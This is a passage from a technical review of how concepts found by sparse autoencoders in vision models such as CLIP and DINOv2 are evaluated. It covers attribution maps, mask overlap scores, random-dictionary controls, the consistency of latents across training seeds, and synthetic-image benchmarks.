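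Suppose an image has four patches (pills, face, floor and wall), and the latent has an activation of 1 when the pills and the face are both visible and 0 otherwise. An attribution map might rank the patches in the order pills, face, floor, wall. Revealing them in that order gives activations of 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. If the latent is most active at the floor's position and then at the wall's, ranking the patches by activation gives the order floor, wall, pills, face. The activations are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.25.

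Han and colleagues ran this test on the Large version of CLIP. They trained a separate Matryoshka SAE for each layer on 500 million ImageNet patches and compared the four attribution methods with a ranking by activation. Across the layers, ordering the patches by attribution restored the activation much faster than ordering them by activation. AttnLRP did best, and Kim and colleagues add that integrated gradients came close. Attribution gave a modest improvement even for latents that are active on their own evidence, as expected if many of them also depend on some context.

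The methods may rank differently on other questions. Kim and colleagues also traced concepts in one layer of ResNet50, a convolutional network, back to concepts in an earlier layer. Integrated gradients did best when they inserted and deleted the earlier concepts in order of importance. Inserting only the concepts with positive scores sometimes produced a stronger response than inserting all of them, because some concepts reduce the target's response.

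Insertion tests show the model a few patches on a blank canvas, which looks unlike any photograph in its training data, and the sharp edges between patch and canvas could themselves activate or suppress a latent. The tests also measure whether patches are sufficient to activate the latent, not whether they are necessary. If a latent responds to any dog and the picture contains two, inserting one may restore the whole activation, so that inserting the other adds nothing to the curve.

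Han and colleagues describe the highlighted patches as causes of the activation, while Kim and colleagues call the maps a proxy and say they do not claim formal causal identification. Kim and colleagues' description fits the evidence better. The insertion test intervenes on the image, so it can support a causal claim about the order of the patches as a whole, but it doesn't confirm each score in the map.

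### Earlier maps for concepts

Researchers made attribution maps for concepts before SAEs became common. CRAFT, the factorisation method of Fel and colleagues, produces one for each of its concepts. It calculates how much of each concept a crop contains by solving an optimisation problem, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. Fel and colleagues instead used implicit differentiation, which derives the gradient from the conditions that the solution must satisfy. With that gradient, they could apply ordinary attribution methods to a concept as if it were a class score.

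L-CRP, from *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022), applies relevance propagation to networks that outline or locate objects. A normal attribution map for such a network tends to look like the predicted outline, so it adds little information. L-CRP instead follows the relevance that passes through one concept at a time, which gives a separate map for each concept the network used.

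The method also gives each concept a context score, which measures how much of its evidence lies in the background rather than on the object. For example, a concept that helps a network detect boats gets a high score if its evidence lies on the water. Water is often good evidence for a boat, so a high score isn't necessarily a fault, but it indicates that the network may fail on a boat in a car park.

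### Attribution maps against masks

If an attribution map locates the evidence for a concept, one can compare it with human masks, as with an activation map. *SPARC* did this on COCO with an SAE whose latents are shared between a DINO image model and CLIP's image and text encoders. The SAE takes one vector per image from each model, so attribution is the only way to locate its latents in the image. For each class, *SPARC* summed the activations of all latents that were active at least 50 times for that class and computed an attribution map for the sum.

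| What the map explains | Mean IoU, DINO | Mean IoU, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the class's latents | 0.137 | 0.131 |
| Match between the latents of the image and of the class name | 0.143 | 0.138 |
| CLIP's own similarity to the class name | – | 0.157 |
| Sum of the class's latents, in an earlier shared SAE (USAE) | 0.096 | 0.035 |

The same attribution technique reached an IoU of 0.305 when applied to DETR, a network trained to detect objects. The latents locate objects almost as well as CLIP's similarity scores do, but all these maps match the masks poorly. DETR learned from labelled boxes around objects, so its low score suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the attribution technique. Choosing latents by how often they are active may also lower their scores, because a latent for indoor scenes could easily be active for 50 pictures of cats, and its map would include the furniture.

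Attribution usually targets a concept's direction in activation space, which is the same for every image. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* instead targets the average vector of the patches in the image that activate the concept most strongly, the "SuperActivators". A direction for "person" might also respond to pans and jars, because people in the training images often stand in kitchens. The average over the strongest patches in one image should be more specific.

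The study tested nine attribution methods with both targets. The table shows F1 scores against human masks for three of them. In the last three columns, the first number is for the usual target and the second is for the image-specific one. Each concept is a linear classifier trained on labeled activations from CLIP or Llama 3.2 Vision, a model that reads text and images. LIME, which is similar to KernelSHAP, fits a linear model to the results of hiding different parts of the image.

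| Model and dataset | Activation map | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, COCO | 0.65 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.49 → 0.55 | 0.43 → 0.48 |
| Llama, Pascal | 0.59 | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| Llama, OpenSurfaces | 0.31 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 0.62 |
| CLIP, COCO | 0.63 | 0.29 → 0.40 | 0.35 → 0.37 | 0.28 → 0.35 |
| CLIP, Pascal | 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.52 |
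| CLIP, OpenSurfaces | 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.50 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.49 |

The image-specific target helped in every case shown here, though often by very little. More surprisingly, the plain activation map matched the masks better than any attribution map in three of the six rows, although it needs no attribution. It did much worse on OpenSurfaces, a dataset of materials and surfaces.

Concepts found without labels gave mixed results too. For concepts from k-means clustering on COCO, LIME with the image-specific target did better than the activation map in Llama (0.52 against 0.42) but worse in CLIP (0.38 against 0.47). An evaluator therefore can't assume that the more elaborate map will be closer to the mask. Attribution isn't meant to match the mask, and an attribution map that includes the context a latent depends on should overlap less with the object.

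The study also reports better insertion scores for the image-specific target. These scores are harder to interpret because each map's score depends on how quickly the image comes to resemble that map's own target. A target made from patches of the same image is probably easier to match than a general direction.

### When the concept is right and the place is wrong

Several tests of where a concept activates in an image use concept bottleneck models, which first score the image for a list of concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model adds a layer of concept scores to an already trained network. Like TCAV, it trains a classifier for each concept, here on about 100 images with the concept and 100 without it.

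Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether the concepts in post-hoc models are present in the image and in the right place. They used CUB and its body-part points. Let $E_{hw,k}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(h, w)$ in the network's last convolutional layer, and let $c_k$ be the concept's weight for that channel. The model averages each channel over all $N$ positions before applying the weights, so the concept's score is

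$$\sum_k c_k \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h,w} E_{hw,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h,w}\Big(\sum_k c_k E_{hw,k}\Big).$$

The sum in brackets gives one number per position, and Aysel and colleagues use these numbers, up to a constant factor, as the concept's map. Because the numbers average to the concept's score, the map divides the score exactly among the positions. However, the map doesn't trace the evidence further back to the pixels, and each position in a late layer depends on a large part of the image.

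In many cases, even the concepts that mattered most for a prediction were not in the image. When they were, the map often covered the whole bird or highlighted the wrong part. Aysel and colleagues think one cause is that concepts are naturally correlated.

Better training labels don't solve the problem. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, tested six concept bottleneck models trained on labelled concepts. They computed an attribution map for each concept and measured what share of its positive values fell inside the concept's mask:

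$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\, \max(A_{hw}, 0)}{\sum_{h,w} \max(A_{hw}, 0)},$$

where $M_{hw}$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and $A_{hw}$ is the attribution. (The name stands for "energy pointing game".) With Grad-CAM, a common attribution method for convolutional networks, the shares were about 40% or less on CUB, around 16% on PartImageNet and around 5% on Pascal-Part. Yet most of the models predicted over 95% of the concept labels correctly.

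Scores differ between the datasets partly because the annotated parts differ in size. A map spread evenly over the image has an EPG equal to the mask's share of the area, so a score of 5% is below chance for a wing that fills a fifth of the image but well above chance for an eye that fills a thousandth. Dividing the score by the mask's share would make small and large parts easier to compare.

These results show that a concept can agree with image labels almost perfectly while the evidence for it lies mostly outside the region where people see it. The models learned from labels, so the results don't directly measure how well SAE latents are localized, but an image-level F1 can't rule out the same mismatch for a discovered concept.

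### Latents active everywhere except on the object

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of about 32,000 concepts in DINOv2, reports "elsewhere" concepts, which reverse the usual pattern by activating all over the image except on a particular object. It also found that a classifier built on the model's activations uses them.

Suppose a dog covers 60 of an image's 256 patches, and an "elsewhere" latent for dogs is active on the other 196. Its IoU with the dog mask is zero, the worst possible score. But if the latent is active in every image that contains a dog and in no others, it detects dogs perfectly at the image level, with an F1 of 1. Both scores are correct, because the image-level score doesn't depend on where in the image the latent is active.

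The latent's map perfectly matches the inverted dog mask, but its meaning is still ambiguous because an ordinary background latent could have the same map. On a picture of an empty lawn, the background latent is active, but an "elsewhere" latent, which responds to the surroundings only when a dog is present, is not. If the latent depends on the dog, covering the dog should also deactivate it on the grass.

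Attribution can help here if the target is the activation at a patch of grass. The map should then highlight the dog. The total activation over all patches would be a worse target, because the dog raises the activation on the grass but may suppress it on the dog's own patches, and the two effects could partly cancel. A map without negative values would also hide this.

### Comparing the evidence without masks

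Alshami and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no masks. If a concept stands for one thing, they reason, its evidence should look similar from one image to the next. They compute the measure, which they call semantic coherence, as follows:

1. For each image that activates the concept, compute an attribution map and scale its positive values so that they add up to 1.
2. Run the same image through DINOv2 and enlarge its grid of patch vectors to the size of the image.
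3. Average these vectors, weighting each position by its attribution. This gives one vector that describes the concept's evidence in the image.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between these vectors for every pair of images, and average over all pairs.

For the "Despair" latent, the third step would produce a vector that describes mostly pills, whereas weighting by activation would describe the floor.

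For the six models trained with labels, the average similarity was between 0.46 and 0.52 on CUB, and between 0.34 and 0.45 on the two datasets with smaller parts. These scores look respectable next to the models' low EPG scores. Alshami and colleagues attribute the difference to maps that are consistently too broad. If the map for "wing" always covers the whole bird, the highlighted regions look similar across images even though they don't isolate the wing. Coherence therefore can't replace a mask for checking whether a concept has the right name. The scores also need a baseline, since two random regions from different bird photographs may already be quite similar.

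Averaging over pairs can also fail to distinguish a polysemantic concept, such as one that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, from a single varied concept, because the two could have the same average. To detect polysemantic concepts, Alshami and colleagues cluster the evidence vectors of the 15 images with the highest scores for each concept. They count a concept as visually polysemantic if its vectors fall into clearly separate groups, and they report the share of such concepts at different levels of strictness.

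They applied both measures to five models that find their own concepts. Coherence was low for all five, but two of the three SAE-based models, both with Matryoshka SAEs, had the smallest share of polysemantic concepts. An older measure ranked these two among the most polysemantic. It uses a vision-language model to describe the evidence and measures how much the descriptions vary, so it penalises concepts with varied descriptions even if the images look alike. In a user study, both of the newer measures correlated with people's judgements, the visual one more strongly. The ranking also held when other image models replaced DINOv2, which matters because one of the two top-ranked SAEs was trained on features related to DINO.

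Alshami and colleagues used one attribution method for three of the models and the models' own maps for the other two, so some of the differences between the models may come from the maps.

### How far to trust the maps

An attribution map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains what the model has learned should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed nearly the same when the upper layers were random. These two methods seem to respond largely to edges in the image.

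This old result helps in reading a newer one. Alshami and colleagues repeated their EPG test with three attribution methods. On CUB, the choice of method changed the scores far more than the choice of model did:

| Attribution method | Lowest of six models | Highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Input × gradient | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that failed the randomisation test, gets the best scores. It multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a map of fine detail, so it may highlight a bird only because the bird is in sharp focus and the leaves behind it are blurred. Choosing an attribution method because its maps fit the masks would therefore favour methods that find objects well, whether or not the model relies on those objects.

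The ranking of the models also changed with the attribution method. The correlation between the rankings from Grad-CAM and input × gradient was 0.54 on PartImageNet, −0.03 on CUB and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. On CUB, one model came last with Grad-CAM and tied for first with input × gradient. These correlations are unreliable because there were only six models and the differences between them were small, but they give no reason to trust a ranking from a single method. All three methods gave much lower scores on the two datasets with small parts than on CUB, so that broader finding is more robust.

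Kim and colleagues similarly found that a map for a class score can fit the object's mask better than another map but be worse at predicting the model's behaviour. They computed maps on 752 ImageNet images with object masks. For VGG16, a convolutional network, Guided Backpropagation placed 48% of its attribution inside the mask, compared with 43% for Grad-CAM. But when they set 200 random pixels to zero and measured how well each map predicted the change in the class score, the correlation was 0.02 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.18 for Grad-CAM.

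They also tried to manipulate the maps. For 100 pairs of images, they altered one image so that its map resembled the other's while the network's output stayed nearly the same. They changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to see. With several methods, the evidence for a goldfish disappeared from the map although the network still recognised the fish. Their own method for convolutional networks was the most resistant of the six they compared. Such an attack on an SAE evaluation is unlikely, but the experiment shows that images that look identical and get the same prediction can have very different maps.

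Most of this evidence concerns convolutional networks and class scores. For SAE latents in transformers, AttnLRP and integrated gradients have the best support so far from the insertion tests. It seems sensible to compute both maps and be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on which one you use.

### What a mismatch with the mask means

Even a perfect attribution map would show only where the evidence is. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of latents that are active on nearly the same regions of the same images but represent different properties, such as whether a bird has a pattern and how dense the pattern is. A mask can't distinguish these latents, just as it can't distinguish "zebra" from "stripes".

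A vision-language model stood in for people to test how much they could learn from a latent's top images with the active regions marked. The model predicted which of two similar images would activate the latent more. For latents of DINOv3 on CUB, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so knowing where a latent is active left much of its meaning unclear. Adding images with low activation raised the accuracy to 70%.

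Gu and colleagues also trace class-token latents in a way that gives more than a location. They compute the gradient $g_p$ of the latent's activation with respect to the vector of each patch $p$ one layer below, and keep the smallest set of patches $P$ that accounts for 80% of the total gradient strength. A second SAE, trained on the patches, has its own latents with strengths $z_{p,k}$ and directions $w_k$. The importance of patch latent $k$ is then

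$$\sigma_k = \sum_{p \in P} \big|\, z_{p,k}\; g_p^{\top} w_k \,\big| .$$

The product $g_p^{\top} w_k$ estimates how much the class-token latent would change if latent $k$ became one unit stronger at patch $p$. These products give a list of patch-level concepts behind the image-level one. The list is only as informative as those concepts, which also need checking.

An attribution map may not fit the mask for at least two reasons besides a faulty map. The latent may not represent the named concept, or it may represent the concept but the model may recognise it from different pixels than the ones people marked as the object.

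Suppose people have named a latent "horn" because it is active on pictures of rhinoceroses, but its attribution map covers the animal's whole body. The latent could represent rhinoceroses and have the wrong name. The model could also use it to estimate whether a horn is present, based on the body, because nearly every rhinoceros in the training images has a horn. On ordinary photographs, the activations and attribution maps are the same in both cases.

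Changing the image can separate some of these cases. If the latent stays active when the horn is covered, the horn isn't necessary. If it is also active on a cow's horns with the rest of the cow covered, it isn't just a rhinoceros latent. Blanking out the horn can leave its silhouette. Blurring a region avoids the hard edge but can leave the colour and rough shape visible, so a latent that stays active after blurring may still depend on that region. Using both methods, and covering an equally large region elsewhere as a control, makes it less likely that the covering itself causes the result.

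## Comparison with random and retrained concepts

Among thousands of latents, some will match a label or a mask fairly well even if training taught the SAE nothing. To find out how much of a score comes from training, researchers compute the same score for latents they have partly randomized. They also retrain the SAE from a different random starting point, called a seed, and check whether the same latents come back.

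| Control | What is random | What a score as high as the trained SAE's would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random activations | every activation | the score hardly depends on the images |
| Untrained SAE | all weights of the SAE | the score comes from the model's activations or the dictionary's size |
| Frozen decoder | the directions in the dictionary | the score doesn't require learned directions |
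| Frozen encoder | the weighted sums that activate the latents | the score doesn't require learned activation patterns |
| Same SAE, new seed | the starting weights and the order of the data | the score is repeatable, though the latents behind it may differ |

### Scores that an untrained SAE can pass

Klotz and colleagues used the first two controls to test the scores themselves. On CLIP embeddings of CUB and COCO images, they compared their trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. They computed their matching score, without subtracting the untrained baseline, and TAPAScore, which measures whether the matched latents switch on or off as expected when one attribute in an image changes. They also tested three scores from earlier work:

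- The monosemanticity score (MS) measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, giving more weight to stronger activations.
- The feature monosemanticity score (FMS) trains a classifier to predict labelled attributes from the latents and uses it to judge how well they separate the attributes.
- CKNNA, a neighbourhood measure, checks whether images with similar embeddings still have similar activations after passing through the SAE.

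| Score | Untrained SAE, compared with trained ones | Random activations, compared with trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | clearly lower | clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | near zero | near zero |
| MS | little difference | little difference |
| FMS | little difference on CUB, lower on COCO | little difference on CUB, lower on COCO |
| CKNNA | higher | lower |

MS can fail when the images in a collection already resemble each other. If two random bird photographs have a similarity of 0.6, a latent active on random birds gets an MS of about 0.6. Klotz and colleagues also averaged MS and FMS over all latents, and they acknowledge that neither was designed to grade a whole SAE, so MS may still be useful for comparing individual latents.

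FMS may fail on CUB largely because the dataset's attributes are hard to predict even from good latents, so a random control has less room to score lower. COCO's objects are easier to predict, and the random control's score did fall on that dataset.

Even an untrained SAE can have the structure that CKNNA measures, because random weighted sums roughly preserve the distances between vectors, so similar images tend to activate similar sets of latents. An SAE loses some of this structure when it is trained to rebuild the embedding from a few useful parts. CKNNA drops for random activations because they have no connection to the images.

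Passing this check shows only that the matching score and TAPAScore can distinguish training from no training. A small difference between two trained SAEs could still be meaningless. The trained results also combine four SAE types and six dictionary sizes, so the average can hide individual SAEs that barely beat the control.

### Random dictionaries in language models

Korznikov and colleagues used controls that are harder to beat because part of the SAE still learns. In one, they froze the decoder at random directions and trained the encoder. In another, they froze the encoder's directions and trained the activation thresholds and the decoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

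The tests used text, mainly with Google's Gemma 2 model. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. "Detection" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept; guessing would score 0.5. "Editing" measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a word, such as which country Paris is in, without altering other facts.

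| SAE | Variance reconstructed | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also nearly matched the trained one (0.88 against 0.90) on a test of written descriptions of latents. In that test, one language model describes a latent from its top examples, and a second model uses the description to predict which texts activate the latent.

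These results show that a high score doesn't prove an SAE has found the model's own concepts. But no single control matches the trained SAE on everything. The paper's headline figures use the frozen decoder for detection and the soft-frozen one for editing. Across two models, three layers and two SAE types, trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 comparisons for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal. The detection gap was larger for one SAE type in the later of the two Gemma layers, where the trained SAE scored 0.81 and the best control scored 0.74.

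The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, typically with a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A decoder direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can therefore still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to a learned direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of containing a given true direction within its allowed range, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 to a concept's direction may be good enough for these tests.

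In an early online summary, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that SAEs are "barely better than random baselines". The revised paper is more cautious and calls the findings a critique of current evaluation methods rather than a judgment of SAEs themselves. It recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three controls on the same data and report the gap for each measure.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap et al. randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs trained on these random models had description and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. An SAE can evidently find describable patterns that come from the input data. The same control would be useful for images, since even an untrained network responds differently to a green field and a blue sky.

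### Random latents in CLIP, judged by eye

Korznikov and colleagues also made a small comparison on images. They took SAEs that other researchers had trained on layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of a CLIP model and created a random counterpart for each, with the same design but untrained weights. From both, they selected latents that were active less than 0.1% of the time. For each latent, they looked at ImageNet images from the top and the 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of its activation range, which reveals more than the top images alone.

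Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 represented clearer concepts than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the difference between trained and random latents is "not always sharp".

This is weak evidence about how often trained latents are meaningful, since it consists of example images without scores or counts. A stronger test would mix the trained and random latents and ask people to tell them apart without labels. Selecting rare latents may also have made the random ones look more meaningful. A random latent that is almost never active responds only to images unusually far along its direction. Some of these images are probably close to each other in CLIP's activations, so they could look alike even though the direction is arbitrary.

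Still, if a random latent can produce a row of similar example images, such a row isn't enough to show that training found the concept.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Klotz and colleagues found a clear gap between trained and random latents, while Korznikov and colleagues often found a small one. One reason is that Klotz and colleagues used an untrained SAE as their control, whereas the frozen-decoder controls of Korznikov and colleagues have a fully trained encoder. Matching with labels depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so a latent with a random direction can still learn a useful activation pattern if the encoder is trained.

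The frozen encoder is the closest equivalent in the language experiments, and its results agree better with theirs. Its detection score was lower than the trained SAE's for both SAE types in all three layers. In the table above, it scored 0.14 above guessing, compared with 0.22 for the trained SAE.

Dictionary size probably matters too. The largest dictionary in the image study has 4,096 latents, and the Gemma SAE has 18 times as many. Untrained matching scores rise with dictionary size, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that size alone can also inflate detection scores. The gap that Klotz and colleagues found might therefore shrink in a dictionary as large as ConceptScope's, which has 32,768 latents.

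The CLIP comparison does use a fully untrained SAE, but it evaluates different latents. Label matching picks the best latents for each attribute, whereas Korznikov and colleagues picked latents because they were rare. An SAE can have latents that match many labels very well and thousands of others that nobody can interpret. The CLIP layers also differ, since Klotz and colleagues used the last one.

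Neither study tested frozen-decoder SAEs on labelled images. Doing so would show whether a good match for "beach" requires a learned direction or only a learned encoder.

### Finding the same latent in another run

Retraining tests whether a particular latent depends on an arbitrary choice of seed, which random controls can't test. Latents can't be matched across runs by number because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes, reordering an SAE's latents leaves the SAE unchanged. Latent 4,071 in one run therefore has no special connection to latent 4,071 in another.

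Choi and colleagues therefore pair the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They use Hungarian matching, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose run A has two latents and run B has two:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Matching the most similar pair first joins A1 to B1 and leaves A2 with B2, for an average similarity of 0.50. Hungarian matching joins A1 to B2 and A2 to B1, for an average of 0.83. A more lenient method gives each latent its best partner even if another latent already has it, so A1 and A2 would both get B1. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this lenient average and a strict count that requires the encoder and decoder pairings to agree and both similarities to exceed 0.7.

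After the pairing, Choi and colleagues compute two scores. Decoder cosine similarity (DCS) is the average similarity of the paired directions. Mean coefficient correlation (MCC) is the average correlation between the activations of paired latents on the same inputs. The table shows both scores for CLIP, with 12,288 latents and about 128 active at a time, averaged over pairs of runs from three seeds.

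| Method | Directions (DCS) | Activations (MCC) |
|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| MP-SAE | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| iSAE | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ReLU | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.18 |

An ablation in the same paper, apparently in the same setting, lists an MCC of 0.66 for ConSDL, which would still be the highest. When Choi and colleagues paired latents by their activations on 50,000 images instead of by direction, the methods ranked in the same order on MCC, and only MP-SAE and iSAE swapped places on DCS.

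If both dictionaries consisted of random directions in CLIP's 768 dimensions, a latent's best partner would have a similarity of about 0.14. All the methods score higher, though the Matryoshka SAE isn't much higher. Similarity also varies widely between latents, which the averages don't show. Choi and colleagues count a latent as consistent if its average similarity to its partners in the other two runs exceeds 0.7. By this standard, about 4,000 of the ReLU SAE's 12,288 latents are consistent, compared with about 9,000 for ConSDL.

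### How ConSDL makes runs agree

Choi and colleagues suspect that errors in the encoder's estimates of the latents' strengths mislead the training of the directions, in a different way in each run. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. Each training step works as follows:

1. Keep the dictionary $W$ fixed and find the best non-negative strengths $a$ for each input $x$ by minimising $\tfrac12\lVert x - Wa - b\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$ with an iterative solver.
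2. Keep the set of active latents and adjust their strengths again without the penalty $\lambda$.
3. Keep the strengths fixed and update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. A further penalty applies when two latents active on the same input have very similar directions.

The second step refits the strengths because the first step underestimates them. If an input consists of one direction of length 1 at strength 1, the first step minimises $\tfrac12(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which gives $a = 1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the strength is 0.8, and refitting restores it to 1. The penalty on similar directions prevents duplicates. Without it, the CLIP dictionary had over 5,500 duplicated latents, which raised the DCS from 0.78 to 0.85, so a high consistency score can come partly from duplicates.

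Across two image models and two language models, with several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, ConSDL's average DCS was 0.84 and its average MCC was 0.78. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% above the averages of the six SAE baselines. They are 1.9% and 13.3% above the strongest baseline on each measure, so ConSDL's main advantage is that the same latents are active on the same inputs. However, for the large CLIP dictionary, ConSDL takes over 50 times as long as a ReLU SAE to process a patch and about 12 times as long to train.

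### Does agreement mean the concepts are real?

The true concepts in real activations are unknown, so Choi and colleagues used artificial data with known directions to test whether agreement between runs correlates with recovery of the truth. They created 16 settings by varying the number of directions and how unequal their frequencies were. Across methods and settings, the correlation was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations.

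These correlations are high partly because the settings range from very easy to nearly impossible. In one of the clear exceptions, a setting with 6,144 true directions, two runs of MP-SAE agreed with each other at a DCS of 0.64, but their similarity to the true directions was only 0.25. The runs had made some of the same mistakes. Their activations correlated at 0.10, which would have revealed the problem. MP-SAE shows a milder version of this pattern on CLIP, so its fairly high DCS there is somewhat suspect.

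Agreement between runs is evidence of a real concept only if the runs could have produced different results. If every run used the same frozen random dictionary, its directions would agree perfectly, but that agreement would be uninformative.

The artificial tests also partly address the findings of Korznikov and colleagues, who ran a similar test with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. When the directions had very unequal frequencies, three of their four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, although the SAEs reconstructed 71% of the variance. Choi and colleagues found that recovery depends strongly on the setting. With equally frequent directions, a TopK SAE had an average similarity to the truth of 0.98 for 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions, but only 0.18 for 12,288. It isn't clear which setting is most like a real image model, so neither result shows how many of CLIP's concepts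 an SAE finds. ConSDL recovered nearly everything in all 16 settings, but the data consisted of sparse sums of fixed directions, which exactly matches the method's assumptions.

### Stable averages, unstable latents

For all seven methods in the CLIP table above, the average AUPRC of the best latent for each label had a standard deviation of 0.01 or less across seeds. This includes the Matryoshka SAE, even though most of its latents had no close match in another run.

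The evaluator chooses a new latent for each label in every run. The best latent for "beach" may respond mainly to sand in one run and mainly to surf in the next, and both could have an AUPRC of 0.6. The benchmark then records perfect stability, even though the two latents would respond differently to a desert and a rocky coast.

Averaging also reduces variation. The benchmark covers 1,808 labels in six datasets. If each label's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of the others, the average of the six dataset scores would have a standard deviation of only about 0.007.

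Finally, the runs may represent the same information but divide it differently among their latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The unstable ones were concentrated in a few shared subspaces that did reappear. Suppose the model uses four dimensions for the look of water, and one run learns four perpendicular latents in them. Another run could learn four different ones, each an equal mixture of the first four. Every latent would then have a similarity of only 0.5 to any latent in the other run, although the two sets contain the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that each unstable latent has little effect on its own, which is another reason losing them may not change a benchmark much.

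In an appendix, Choi and colleagues followed one ImageNet photograph through three runs, each time grouping its patches into ten regions with similar latents. The regions were nearly identical across runs, with an agreement of at least 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two latents active on an animal's head also recurred. One responded to animals in close contact, such as nuzzling or huddling, and its partners in the other two runs had similarities of 0.75 and 0.79. The other responded to hearts and romance, with similarities of 0.90 and 0.70. Elsewhere, the paper shows inconsistent TopK latents whose nearest partners responded to unrelated images.

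These are selected examples, so they show that single latents can recur but not how often. The matching regions are even weaker evidence about individual latents, because many different dictionaries would probably group patches of the same fence together.

A good average score can't support a claim about one named concept. Someone who reports that "latent 4,071 means beach" can check it by training several more SAEs and finding the latent's partner in each. They should then measure each partner's F1 for "beach" on new images, without searching again for the best latent. If the partners score well in nine of ten runs, the concept probably doesn't depend on the seed. If they score well in only two, the original latent may still detect beaches reliably within its own SAE, but the evidence doesn't justify saying that the model has a single "beach" concept.

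A concept with no match in another training run isn't necessarily spurious, since that run may have split it (for example, "beach" into "sand" and "surf") or mixed it with related directions. Matching the concept to a combination of a few latents from the other run can test this, with the same safeguards against chance matches as in label matching.

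## Tests with edited and synthetic images

Label matching can't distinguish a latent for sports balls from a latent for tennis if most balls in the test photographs lie on or near a tennis court. Editing a photograph to remove the ball while leaving the court, racket and player unchanged can separate the two, because a latent for balls should switch off and a latent for tennis should stay on.

This works only if the two images are identical except for the ball. Real photographs almost never come in such pairs, so researchers either assemble simple images from known parts or edit real photographs with an image generator.

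### Images built from known parts

Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022) present an early, simple test in *ECLAD*. They wanted to compare concept-discovery methods for convolutional networks without having a person judge each concept.

They made six small datasets of letters. In the dataset "AB", one class shows the letter A with a cork texture, and the other shows a green B. All the images also contain a plus sign, which is irrelevant to the class, and a textured background. A program places these parts, so it can save an exact mask for each. Other datasets contrast C with O, a large B with a small one, or blue letters with green ones. The test has four steps:

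1. Train a classifier on one of the datasets.
2. Run a discovery method on it to get concepts, each with a score for its importance to the classifier.
3. Assign each concept to the part whose mask is closest. The distance adds up how far each pixel of one mask is from the nearest pixel of the other, in both directions.
4. Count the concept as aligned if that part distinguishes the classes and the distance is below a threshold.

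*Representation correctness* is the negative of the aligned concepts' average distance, so 0 is best. *Importance correctness* is the average importance of the aligned concepts minus that of the others, all divided by the highest importance of any concept, so 1 is best.

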